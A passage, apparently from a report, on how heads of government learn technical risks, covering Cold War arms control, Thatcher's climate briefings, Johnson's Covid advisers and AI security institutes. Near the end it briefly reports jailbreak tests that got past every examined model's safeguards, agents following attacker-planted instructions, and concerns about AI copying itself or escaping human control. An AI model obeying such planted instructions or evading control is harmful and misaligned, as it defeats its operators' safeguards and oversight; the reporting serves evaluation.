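The Soviet Union accepted the 4.75 limit in March 1960 but also wanted a moratorium on smaller tests. Neither government knew that the limit would have been far stricter than the Americans thought, especially at the site where the Soviet Union later did most of its underground testing.

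In 1963 the three governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Richards and Zavales think the low opinion of seismology did a lot to prevent a complete ban. Distrust is the best rival explanation. The United States wanted 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union feared spying and offered three. The physicist Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, complained that the Geneva experts had ignored deliberate evasion. His complaint had some merit, because another physicist soon calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A panel of American scientists later thought a factor of ten was more likely.

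Later events support the rival explanation. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor nuclear tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, which removed a technical objection to a complete ban. But political objections remained. Governments did not conclude a ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

### Why a shield could be dangerous

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists thought these defences would make nuclear war more likely, an idea that is hard to explain to politicians because defences sound harmless.

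To use made-up numbers, suppose a country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 800 of them. It could still fire 200 back, enough to deter its rival. If the rival then builds 150 interceptors, each of which can stop one missile, only 50 missiles would get through, which might be too few to deter an attack.

| | No interceptors | 150 interceptors | 150 interceptors and more missiles |
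|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles before the attack | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,750 |
| Missiles left to fire back (a fifth) | 200 | 200 | 350 |
| Missiles that get through | 200 | 50 | 200 |

To get 200 missiles through again, the country has to build 750 more, and its rival will then probably want more too. The defence also makes a crisis more dangerous. A set of 150 interceptors would stop only 15% of a full attack by 1,000 missiles, but 75% of the 200 missiles left after a surprise attack. A country with interceptors therefore does much better by striking first, and its rival knows this.

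The argument depends on missiles being cheaper than the interceptors needed to stop them. If interceptors were very cheap, the rival could keep adding them until the attacker gave up.

### The scientists at Pugwash

Scientists brought this argument to Moscow through unofficial contacts before American leaders did. Soviet and Western scientists had met since 1957 at the Pugwash Conferences, the classic example of a Track 2 dialogue, meaning unofficial talks between experts from different countries. In *Arms Control Physics*, Von Hippel recounts that American scientists proposed to their Soviet colleagues in 1964 a treaty limiting ABMs. He credits two senior Soviet scientists, Lev Artsimovich and Mikhail Millionshchikov, with helping to persuade their government.

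The political scientist Emanuel Adler made a similar case in the 1992 journal issue that Peter Haas introduced. He argued that an American epistemic community worked out the theory of arms control at home, that its ideas spread to the Soviet Union, and that the 1972 ABM Treaty embodied them. Matthew Evangelista studied the Soviet side. His 2023 slides, *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quote a 1972 report to the Soviet Academy of Sciences in which Millionshchikov attributed the ABM Treaty and five other agreements to Pugwash proposals. But Millionshchikov was reporting on a programme he had taken part in, so he had a reason to overstate its influence, much as ControlAI has a reason to overstate its own successes.

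Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines Evangelista's evidence one step at a time. The evidence that Americans persuaded Soviet scientists is fairly strong. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings. Two Americans who knew him before and after those meetings thought they had changed his mind. Private conversations outside the main conferences seem to have mattered a great deal.

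It is harder to show that the scientists then persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader. They had access to him and other top officials, but hardly any record survives of what they said. Soviet leaders did later use the Americans' reasoning, but perhaps only as a convenient way to signal that they were willing to negotiate.

Rani considers two explanations about equally likely. One is that the leaders still had hopes for missile defence and the scientists' warnings were crucial. The other is that the leaders' technical advisers had already concluded that missile defence would never work, so the leaders would have given up almost nothing by signing a treaty. Some influential scientists probably learned something new through Pugwash, but the chance that Brezhnev did is about even.

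### An unfinished lunch at Glassboro

The American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, on 23 June 1967. Kosygin was meeting President Lyndon Johnson in Glassboro, New Jersey, and Johnson asked McNamara to speak over lunch. British ministers had already raised the subject with Kosygin in London that February, according to notes published by the National Security Archive (1967).

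Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*, an official American summary, reports that Kosygin replied that offensive weapons were the real cause of tension. He asked what mankind could gain from an agreement that left them out. McNamara said that he wanted to limit both kinds, and Kosygin said that he would agree to consider them together. Their stated positions were close. Yet the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that when Johnson raised the subject again two days later, Kosygin complained that the Americans only wanted to discuss defences, and Johnson corrected him again.

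Kosygin also said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones, and he accused the Americans of a commercial approach. McNamara's argument depended on that claim about cost, which Kosygin had noticed but treated as a moral failing. He may have understood the rest of the argument well and looked unconvinced because he wasn't ready to agree. He insisted that arms talks had little prospect while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

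The setting made it harder for McNamara to make his case. In August 1967 Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, described a conversation with his Soviet counterpart, Anatoly Dobrynin, in a letter now held by the National Security Archive. Dobrynin thought Johnson had made a mistake in asking McNamara to speak in front of so many people, which had inhibited him. Dobrynin had found McNamara much more convincing in private. Thompson added that lunch had broken up before McNamara finished. Nineteen other people attended the leaders' second lunch.

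Dobrynin also told Thompson that a diplomat could hardly hold his own in an argument about missile defence, because opponents of an agreement could raise technical points that he couldn't dispute. Thompson thought he meant the Soviet military. Even if McNamara had persuaded Kosygin, Kosygin would still have had to defend the argument at home to generals who knew far more about missiles than he did.

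### From Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

Three months after Glassboro, McNamara announced that the United States would build its own missile defence. Krepon recounts in *Robert S. McNamara, Arms Control Hero* that McNamara first explained in great detail why this was unwise, then announced Johnson's decision to go ahead with a "thin" system to defend against China. McNamara understood the argument very well, but Johnson had made the decision and McNamara had to carry it out.

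The thin system was to have 672 interceptors, when the Soviet Union had fewer than 900 launchers that could reach the United States. Krepon thinks the system's size helped persuade Soviet leaders to accept strict limits. This is a strong alternative to the idea that McNamara's reasoning convinced them, since a government doesn't need a theory of stability to want to stop the other side's programme.

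The United States and the Soviet Union were about to announce arms talks in August 1968 when Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The talks did not start until late 1969, under Richard Nixon. The ABM Treaty of 1972 allowed each country two defended sites, and in 1974 they reduced this to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

In an interview published by the National Security Archive, McNamara said that the Americans had "finally proved" to the Soviets that limits on offence required limits on defence. He deserves some credit, but he was assessing his own work, and Evangelista lists other pressures, including the cost of the arms race and the rough equality between the two arsenals. From the record, I think the argument helped mainly by giving both governments a respectable reason to do what they increasingly wanted to do anyway.

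The treaty didn't stop the arms race either. Both countries were learning to put several warheads on one missile, and the Americans' negotiating instructions ruled out limits on such improvements. That left each side free to build the larger offensive forces warned about in the argument.

### Edward Teller and the X-ray laser

Ronald Reagan wanted a shield against nuclear missiles, and Edward Teller told him that science might provide one. Teller had helped found the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, where physicists were working on an X-ray laser. A nuclear bomb exploding in space would power the laser, which would fire beams at enemy missiles in the instant before the explosion destroyed it.

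On 23 March 1983 Reagan announced the research programme that became the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Roy Woodruff, who was then in charge of the laser work, later wrote in a confidential memo that Teller's discussion with Reagan was probably a "major factor" in the decision (Los Angeles Times, 1988). Woodruff also complained that Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, had given the country's top policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect statements" about the laser (Los Angeles Times, 1987). He resigned as head of weapons development in 1985 over the dispute.

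The General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates the government for Congress, had already looked into the laser research programme. GAO (1986) described many unresolved issues and said that the laboratory's own scientists had questioned the accuracy of some test data. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), which examined Woodruff's complaint, reports that Woodruff himself and other staff had made statements similar to most of the ones he was complaining about. A congressman called the investigation biased and asked GAO to retract it, but The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) reports that GAO refused.

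Much of the laboratory was optimistic in the early years, so it would be unfair to say that one man deceived a president while everyone around him knew better. But GAO also found that Woodruff had drafted letters to officials to clarify what one of the scientists had told them, and that the laboratory's director asked him not to send them. Teller could write to the White House, but Woodruff, who was responsible for the project, could not get a correction there. Public disagreement was one of the few ways left for a president to find out that the experts were divided, but after GAO's report, Energy Secretary John Herrington told weapons scientists not to disagree in public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

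The main rival explanation is that Reagan had already made up his mind. He had disliked relying on the threat of retaliation for years and had great faith in American technology, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff encouraged his interest in missile defence a month before the speech. Teller's letter about the laser that most worried Woodruff dates from December 1983, nine months after the speech, so it can't have caused it. The speech didn't mention X-ray lasers. Teller probably strengthened a belief that Reagan already held, and later helped sustain it with overoptimistic claims about a weapon that Livermore never got to work.

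We don't know how much Reagan understood about the laser. He clearly used what Teller told him, or at least acted in line with it, which shows that a leader can use technical advice without much knowledge or judgement. Teller had been right to raise the possibility of cheating in 1958, so ignoring him would not have protected a leader. A leader needed someone who could say which of Teller's claims the data supported.

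### Margaret Thatcher's day on the climate

Margaret Thatcher's chemistry degree and work as a research chemist before entering politics prepared her better than most leaders for a scientific briefing, but she was still a difficult audience at first. When her chief scientific adviser raised climate change in 1979, she asked whether he wanted her to "worry about the weather", according to *May 21 1990 Houghton presents to Thatcher's Cabinet* (2026), from the history blog All Our Yesterdays.

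Thatcher's interest in climate change grew through repeated contact with the diplomat Crispin Tickell. On a flight home from Paris, she asked for ideas for the 1984 G7 summit, and he suggested climate change. NBR's *Thatcher first to tackle climate change* recounts that she summoned him to Downing Street the next day to brief her. In September 1988 she gave a speech on the environment to the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences.

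On 26 April 1989 Margaret Thatcher spent a day at a seminar on climate change at Downing Street. By her own description in Hansard (1989), the record of Parliament, ministers met people from universities, research institutes and industry to discuss the science of climate change, ways of reducing the greenhouse effect, and international policy. The Cabinet Office prepared a 31-page briefing for her (Margaret Thatcher Foundation, *Prime Minister's Seminar on Global Climate Wednesday 26 April*, 2016). No head of government is known to have spent as long with experts at an AI summit.

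The technical point was that carbon dioxide, mostly from burning fossil fuels, was warming the planet. The Herald reported that the seminar's main response was nuclear power, along with saving energy and using more substitute fuels. Ministers planned to win over the public by contrasting the large threat from warming with the "negligible" risks of nuclear power. That conclusion suited Thatcher, who had supported nuclear power for years and had fought a long strike by coal miners. She may have accepted the science because it was right, because it helped the case for nuclear power, or both.

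There is good evidence that she learned some of the science. That October, she asked for more scientific detail in her upcoming speech to the UN General Assembly, and officials consulted specialists at her request. A leader who only wanted to sound concerned would be unlikely to ask for that. In May 1990 she invited John Houghton, who led the IPCC's scientific work, to present the panel's findings to her cabinet. The same month she opened the Hadley Centre, which still does climate research for the British government.

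The seminar's main policy fared worse. On 9 November 1989, the day after her UN speech, the government withdrew nuclear power stations from the sale of the electricity industry and shelved its plans for further reactors. It did so because it had learned since April that nuclear power would cost too much, not because the science had changed.

Thatcher's emphasis later changed as well. In her 2002 book *Statecraft*, she criticised alarm about the climate and worried that it gave people on the left an excuse for more government. She still knew her chemistry, but by then climate policy meant international targets and limits on industry, which she disliked much more than nuclear power stations. This may have been motivated reasoning, as with the Danish councillors. A full day with scientists can give a leader lasting knowledge, but it doesn't determine how she will want to use it 13 years later.

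### What these leaders had in common

Kosygin, Reagan and Thatcher had all encountered the technical risk in question well before the famous meeting about it. The same was true of Ursula von der Leyen in Dublin. A single meeting therefore tends to get credit for what a leader learned over several years, often from an official or colleague who received little public attention.

Leaders' existing aims also affected how they used the information. Reagan welcomed a technology that promised the shield he wanted, Thatcher's ministers chose a remedy the government already favoured, and the Soviet Union limited ABMs once it had several other reasons to do so. These examples don't show that the information had no effect, and neither does the Brazilian mayors' wish for more revenue.

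The experts' numbers went out of date quickly. When the Nevada tests changed the seismic estimates, Killian and Fisk could take the correction to the officials who needed it within about two months. Woodruff's corrections about the laser were never sent. A summit that invites a scientist for one morning has no obvious way to send leaders a correction if he changes his mind the following week.

### The meetings nobody remembers

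Historians rarely write books about briefings after which nothing happened, which makes it hard to judge from Pugwash or Glassboro whether expert meetings work. Suppose such meetings had no effect, and one international dispute in ten ended in a treaty anyway. Out of 200 meetings, each about a different dispute, about 20 would still come before a treaty. Participants in those 20 would sincerely believe that they had helped, and historians could write many books based on their accounts.

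The cases that went badly are unrepresentative in the same way. The X-ray laser is famous because of a scandal, and presidents must have received many other optimistic briefings that did no harm.

In a comment on Rani's study, an arms control researcher warned against choosing a case because of how it ended. Rani replied that the aim was to find out how much a Track 2 dialogue could achieve at its best. This makes sense for a donor, because if one dialogue in fifty prevents a war, it could justify paying for the other forty-nine. It is less helpful to a host who wants to know what the next summit is likely to achieve.

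A better method is to compare cases with different outcomes. According to a note in Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995), his larger study compared issues on which scientists and activists worked across borders with issues on which they didn't, and included cases where Soviet policy became more moderate and cases where it did not. Scientists may choose to work on issues where they expect to succeed, so the comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation, but it is much stronger evidence than a single success.

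Secrecy also affects which cases historians can study. In November 1989 an MP asked Thatcher to publish the papers from her climate seminar and a list of the experts who took part. According to Hansard, she answered "No" and gave no reason. The government released many of the files in 2016, 27 years after the seminar. If the files on the Bletchley summit take as long, they will be released in 2050.

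### Talks between American and Chinese experts on AI

The closest successors to Pugwash are the Track 2 dialogues on AI between American and Chinese experts. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one on AI and national security in 2019. Yoshua Bengio and other Western scientists have met Chinese colleagues since October 2023 in another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on several "red lines", including one that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval.

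Two months later, ministers at the Seoul summit issued a statement that listed models copying themselves without permission among their concerns. The earlier text may have influenced them, but researchers had worried about self-copying AI for years, so both texts could have drawn on the same work. China didn't endorse the Seoul statement. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in the Brookings dialogue had discussed limits on military AI well before then, but neither government has publicly shown that it got the idea from them. There is good evidence that these meetings produce agreement among scientists, but no public evidence yet that they have changed what an American or Chinese leader believes.

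Evangelista's work gives some reasons to expect less from meetings between Chinese and American experts than from Pugwash. Soviet and American scientists had almost no other way to discuss security in 1957, whereas Chinese and American experts have many other contacts, so a meeting between them is less unusual. Respected Soviet scientists also had privileged access to their leaders. Evangelista asks whether Chinese scientists have it too, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He found that after Soviet politics opened up in 1989, experts and activists could promote their ideas more freely but had less success in getting the government to adopt them. Access to a closed government can therefore be more useful, though it is hard to get.

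Unofficial visitors can also explain their own country's politics, which may be as useful as explaining the technology. In Moscow in April 1985, Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists advised his hosts to stop treating Star Wars as an obstacle to disarmament. He said that American political support for Star Wars would disappear if both sides began cutting their missiles. A Chinese scientist could give American colleagues similar advice about Beijing, even if nobody at the meeting learned anything new about AI.

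## Advisers inside government

The main alternative to occasional summits is permanent science advice, meaning the people and procedures that regularly bring scientific knowledge to those who govern. An adviser who sees a leader every week can repeat an explanation, correct it, and notice what the leader has misunderstood. James Killian could quickly pass on the corrected seismic estimates partly because he worked for Eisenhower full time.

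Boris Johnson, Britain's prime minister, had advice of this kind throughout the Covid-19 pandemic. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, briefed him regularly. They also chaired the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022 and drew on more than 350 scientists. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) examines how well this worked. As chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, Hallett could demand private notes and question ministers in public, so we know far more about what Johnson understood than about what any leader at an AI summit understood.

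### What Johnson found hard

Vallance wrote private notes almost every evening. On 4 May 2020, after a meeting about schools, he described Johnson as "clearly bamboozled". Ten days later he wrote that Johnson could remember the different types of Covid test for one session but then forgot them. In June Johnson had difficulty with relative and absolute risk. A drug that cuts the chance of dying from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000 halves the relative risk but lowers the absolute risk by only 0.1 percentage points, and a prime minister who confuses the two could badly misjudge what a measure is worth. On 22 July, four months after the first lockdown began, Vallance wrote that Johnson "just couldn't get" the idea of a doubling time.

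Johnson's view of the danger also changed from week to week. Courthouse News' *Boris Johnson bamboozled by Covid data, inquiry hears* quotes another entry from May, in which he asked whether the government had overstated the disease's lethality. Vallance (2025) recorded in *Extracts from Sir Patrick Vallance's Notebooks* that Johnson arrived on 26 October talking of "terrible, terrible numbers" and wanting local lockdowns fast.

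These notes need some caution because Vallance wrote them late in the day, under great stress, to let off steam. He also didn't think Johnson was unusual. He told the inquiry that when a science adviser from another European country mentioned a leader's trouble with exponential curves, the other advisers on the call burst out laughing. City AM's *Boris Johnson was ‘bamboozled’ by Covid-19 data, Vallance tells inquiry* reports that Vallance also pointed out that Johnson had given up science at 15 and would readily admit it wasn't his strength. Helen MacNamara, then the deputy cabinet secretary, said many ministers lacked confidence with technical material.

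Johnson told the inquiry that Vallance and Whitty had done "an excellent job" of presenting the science. A leader can evidently be very satisfied with a briefing without understanding it. But Vallance at least knew what Johnson hadn't grasped and could try again the next day. Nobody could do that for the prime ministers who met Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin.

Hallett concludes that ministers never properly grasped the difference between a forecast and a scenario during the pandemic. A forecast estimates what will happen, while a scenario describes what would happen under certain assumptions, for example if the government did nothing. In autumn 2020 the government used worst-case scenarios to justify a second lockdown, and newspapers then attacked the modellers because deaths stayed well below the levels in those scenarios. By 14 December, Vallance noted, Johnson was claiming that the earlier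 graphs had been "wrong". If he meant those scenarios, he had misunderstood them, because a lockdown is supposed to prevent the worst case. Leaders could easily make the same mistake with a scenario in which AI escapes human control.

### The cost of a week

Suppose infections double every T days until a lockdown starts, and then shrink at a rate that doesn't depend on the starting date. The size of the wave is then proportional to the number of new infections on the day the lockdown starts. Waiting a week multiplies the size of the wave by 2^(7/T), and starting a week earlier prevents a fraction 1 − 2^(−7/T) of its infections.

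| Doubling time | Growth in one week | Share of the wave prevented by starting a week earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5.0 times | 80% |
| 5 days | 2.6 times | 62% |
| 6 days | 2.2 times | 55% |
| 7.4 days | 1.9 times | 48% |

Johnson announced the first lockdown on 23 March 2020. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates from modelling that locking down a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by 1 July, or 48% of deaths in the first wave. In the simple model above, that matches a doubling time of about 7.4 days. The epidemic had been growing faster than this, but the government asked people to avoid social contact from 16 March, so the last week of delay probably led to fewer deaths than a week without restrictions would have.

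The 23,000 figure is uncertain. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* explains that it comes from 2021 modelling and covers only the first wave. Nobody can say with confidence whether an earlier lockdown would have reduced the total of 227,000 deaths Britain recorded before the pandemic was declared over in 2023.

Repeated briefing makes a leader more dependent on the adviser being right, and Johnson's scientific advisers also had the growth rate wrong. On 16 March he told the public that cases could double every five or six days, which was their estimate. According to the blog julesandjames (2023), which is severely critical of SAGE, the group's minutes corrected the doubling time to about three days only on 23 March. During that crucial week, even a prime minister who understood exponential growth perfectly would have thought that waiting seven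 days would make the epidemic a little more than twice as large. On the corrected figure, it would have been about five times as large.

Poor mathematics can't explain the whole delay, and Johnson might have acted just as late if he had understood every graph. Dunton (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, reports that all four UK governments failed to appreciate the scale of the threat early in 2020, although they knew what a reasonable worst case looked like. The inquiry called February a "lost month". Markson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry*, also reports its finding that a toxic and chaotic culture around Johnson made both the advice and the decisions worse.

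### Asking, agreeing and hearing back

The questions ministers ask limit how useful an adviser can be. Vallance told the inquiry that the government often asked questions too detailed for the available evidence, and requests to test very specific policies overwhelmed the modellers. Other requests were so vague that scientists had to spend time rewriting them first.

John Edmunds, one of the modellers, said that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March because its members weren't sure that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Ministers were waiting for scientists to tell them what the options would do, so they had less reason to consider one that the scientists hadn't modelled. The same could happen with AI if advisers privately decide that no government would agree to pause the training of new models, and so never work out what a pause would involve.

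SAGE's minutes usually gave a single agreed view. A review of the 2009 swine flu pandemic had recommended this, and one participant estimated that reaching agreement delayed advice by two days at most. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist who advised the government, objected that the minutes left out minority opinions and so steered ministers towards one course of action. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, thought the alternative was worse, because a prime minister who heard five opinions would ask which one to listen to and end up deciding on one person's word.

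Hallett mostly sides with Van-Tam, but wants future minutes to record how confident the group is, explain what the uncertainty depends on, and set out a range of options for ministers. That would bring SAGE closer to what Roger Pielke calls an honest broker. Her approach seems right for an epidemic, where experts can usually agree on something after two days of argument. It would work less well for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. A committee that included both Hinton and Yann LeCun could argue for much longer without agreeing, and any number it did agree on would hide their disagreement, which is what a leader most needs to know about.

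On 20 September 2020, Johnson met scientists who disagreed with his own advisers, along with Anders Tegnell, who ran Sweden's much looser Covid response. The next day, SAGE recommended considering a short lockdown, but Johnson chose milder measures. The dissenters may have persuaded him, or he may have invited them because he already disliked lockdowns.

Information rarely travelled from ministers back to the scientists. Vallance and Whitty didn't tell SAGE what ministers had said. This protected the scientists from political pressure, but it also kept the people who drew the graphs from finding out which ones had confused the prime minister. James Rubin, who chaired the group on behaviour, said its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

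In public, ministers made the scientists sound more powerful than they were. Speakers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of the government's 30 press conferences between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett criticises this because ministers also had to weigh jobs, schooling and much else, and the phrase hid their responsibility for the result. It also hid a gap in the advice, which Starmer (2025) acknowledged had lacked proper economic and social modelling in his statement to Parliament on the inquiry's findings. Johnson heard much more about infections than about what lockdowns would do to people's lives.

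### When there is only one adviser

Northern Ireland had no chief scientific adviser for the whole government in 2020. Its ministers got scientific advice through the health department, from its scientific adviser, Ian Young, and the chief medical officer, Michael McBride. Young was ill from 12 February to 23 March. On 27 April, five weeks after the lockdown began, he set up the group that adapted SAGE's findings for Northern Ireland. McBride told the inquiry that small governments have too many "single critical points of failure".

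He was also a manager in the department he advised from, and Hallett doubts that he could keep the two roles apart. She recommends making his post independent. She also found no evidence that the politicians ever asked for SAGE's papers, so they were partly at fault.

Wales at first had no epidemic model of its own, so officials scaled estimates for the whole UK down to about 5% of their value. A small country that relies on another government's tests of an AI model would have to make similar adjustments, and might have no staff who know how.

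### An office for Congress

Ministers can get advice from their departments, but legislators have to question those departments, so they need their own advisers. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995) explains that Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 mainly to get technical advice that didn't come from the executive branch.

Six senators and six members of the House, split equally between the parties, oversaw the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Committees requested studies, and OTA's staff brought in outside experts and interested groups to advise on each one. The reports set out options, usually without recommending any. Vary Coates, who had worked at OTA, writes in The Scientist's *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be Privatized* that the office produced nearly 800 reports, all released to Congress and the public at the same time.

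In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote a paper for OTA on Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which judged the chance of a near-perfect defence too remote to be a basis for policy. The Pentagon wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA had other experts review it and stood by it. Roy Woodruff was unable to send his corrections about the X-ray laser to the White House, but members of Congress could read a sceptical assessment of the whole idea. They kept funding the programme, though they gave Reagan less than he asked for.

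It is hard to say how much influence OTA had overall. Coates claims only that a report occasionally had an identifiable effect. Lie detectors may be an example. In 1983 an OTA review found little scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private companies from doing so. Trade unions had also campaigned for the ban, so OTA was not solely responsible. OTA probably had most of its influence in less visible ways, such as by teaching committee staff enough to ask a witness a better question. Nobody seems to have tested what members of Congress knew before and after reading a report.

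Congress closed OTA in September 1995. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that this would save $22 million a year and eliminate 200 jobs. Republicans had just won control of both chambers, and *Fact Sheet* (Graves and Schuman, 2019) traces the decision to a political pledge to make cuts. Opponents of OTA said that it duplicated work available elsewhere. This was more than an excuse, since members had worried about duplication when they set the office up. Its studies also often took a year or more, a long time for legislators who had to vote sooner.

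The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that OTA had survived for two decades by being useful to both parties and avoiding sides. This earned it a reputation for fairness, but no powerful group depended on it enough to fight for it. *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* (Leary, 1995) described OTA as widely praised but little known to the public, which left it poorly placed to resist budget cuts.

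The law that created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is still in force, but Congress doesn't fund the office. Much of its work has moved to the Government Accountability Office, whose science and technology team planned to grow from 49 analysts to 140 (Sargent 2020, *The Office of Technology Assessment*). A study that Congress ordered in 2018 recommended strengthening that team and creating a new office for a science adviser to Congress, but it didn't assess whether to bring OTA back.

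### Four pages for MPs

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, known as POST, is much smaller. It began in 1989 with private donations. Parliament took over the funding in 1993 and made the office permanent in 2001. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees it. Its best-known product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that outside experts check before publication.

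A busy MP is far more likely to finish a POSTnote than one of OTA's reports, which could run to hundreds of pages. But MPs don't necessarily read the briefings available to them. In October 2020 POST published one on machine-learning systems whose decisions are hard to explain, a basic difficulty in AI safety. In the Appraise poll two and a half years later, most MPs still didn't claim to understand what AI meant for society. That wasn't POST's fault, since many of them had probably never thought they needed to know.

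The main evaluation is a 2017 study by Caroline Kenny and colleagues, some of whom worked at POST. It was based partly on surveys and interviews in Parliament, where people said they used research to form opinions and scrutinise the government, but also to support views they already held. The study is good evidence that MPs and their staff want research from sources they trust. However, it relied on their own accounts of their habits and didn't test whether they had learned anything from a POSTnote.

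### Governments that run their own tests

POST and OTA summarised other people's research, but the UK AI Security Institute, which the government launched at Bletchley, does its own. Its staff test advanced models, sometimes before release, so they can tell a minister how often a model failed and what they did to make it fail.

In May 2024 the institute published results for five unnamed models. Some could answer chemistry and biology questions at the level of a PhD student, and all five remained highly vulnerable to basic "jailbreaks", which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined, but that the time an expert needed had risen from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months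 apart. A minister who heard only one of these two findings might conclude either that safeguards don't work or that the problem was nearly solved.

How such findings reach ministers is only partly documented. The institute grew out of a taskforce whose chairman, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary from June 2023. It is now part of the technology department. The chief scientific adviser offers a second route. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports the adviser, said in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023* (2023) that the office's job was to advise Downing Street on whatever the big issue of the day was, and gave AI as an example. Vallance, who already understood doubling times, became science minister in the technology department in July 2024.

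The public record doesn't show how often a prime minister hears from the institute, which results officials leave out of the summary, or what the prime minister asks. British law lets the government withhold advice on policy it is still developing, and Vallance's notes became public only because of an inquiry into a disaster. The institute may be teaching ministers a great deal, but outsiders can't check.

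The American counterpart provides a rare example of a minister using test results in public. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The next month the White House told it to evaluate Chinese models, and in September it published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with several American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were about twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to follow harmful instructions planted by an attacker.

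Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was right about the direction of the results, which counts as knowledge as defined here. But CAISI had tested only one Chinese company, and he drew a conclusion about foreign AI in general. He also didn't mention that 8% is a worrying failure rate when the request is for help with a weapon. The politicians had chosen the question, and the answer suited them. Nothing suggests that CAISI distorted its findings, but testers who investigate only what ministers ask about will leave the same gaps as the scientists who didn't model a lockdown.

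Both institutes have depended heavily on companies agreeing to give them access to their models. A company that disliked a harsh report could be slower to share its next model, which gives the testers a reason to be tactful. The testers are still more independent than the executives at the G7 lunch in Évian, and they have seen things that an academic at a summit usually hasn't.

### A familiar voice or several new ones

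Permanent advisers, unlike summits, can try again when an explanation fails. Crispin Tickell discussed climate change with Margaret Thatcher repeatedly over several years. Vallance explained the same concepts to Johnson many times, with limited success, but a single forty-minute session on doubling times would presumably have achieved even less. Leaders also come to trust their advisers over time. A leader may admit to a familiar adviser that she doesn't understand a graph, but she would not say so in front of 27 other heads of government.

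The same closeness can narrow what a leader hears. All of SAGE's contact with decision-makers went through two people. They were capable and tried to pass on the range of opinion, but if they had been less honest, the prime minister would have had trouble finding out. Reagan's experience with Edward Teller shows how badly a trusted scientist can mislead a president. A summit with a well-chosen guest list could help, since it might be the only time that year a leader hears someone contradict her usual adviser.

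Permanent offices can also close or change direction. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lasted 23 years and then lost its budget in a few months. The American AI institute got a new name and new priorities within five months of a change of president. An institute inside a ministry has little of the protection it needs to tell ministers what they don't want to hear.

Most countries don't have this choice yet. When the international network of AI safety institutes first met in November 2024, it had ten members, one of which was the EU. Many of the governments at the Bridgetown summit had nobody who could test a frontier model. Their leaders could learn from British or American results, but would still need someone to explain what those results meant for a Caribbean bank or a hospital in Malawi. One or two good advisers could do much of this, though Northern Ireland's experience in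 February 2020 showed that it helps for an adviser to have a deputy.

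## Which briefing methods work

Even a government with one adviser or none must decide how to use the few hours its leader will give to AI. Organisers have tried demonstrations, role-play, courses, technical staff on loan, and experts who disagree. No study has compared these methods or tested any of them on heads of government. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about the highest of the four levels of understanding that a leader could reach through each method.

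| Method | What it asks of a leader | Best evidence so far | Highest level it could plausibly reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live demonstration | Ten minutes of watching | Published accounts from Bletchley | Attention, or knowledge if the presenter gives failure rates |
| Tabletop exercise | Half a day of taking decisions | Facilitators' reflections on 43 games | Judgement |
| Course | Days or months, with homework | A randomised trial with about 200 new officials | Use, though so far only by officials |
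| Technical fellow | A desk and an occasional meeting | A randomised trial that matched researchers with congressional offices | Use by the office, while the leader may learn little |
| Two experts who disagree | An hour or so of asking questions | No trial with politicians | Judgement |

### The chatbot that lied about its trades

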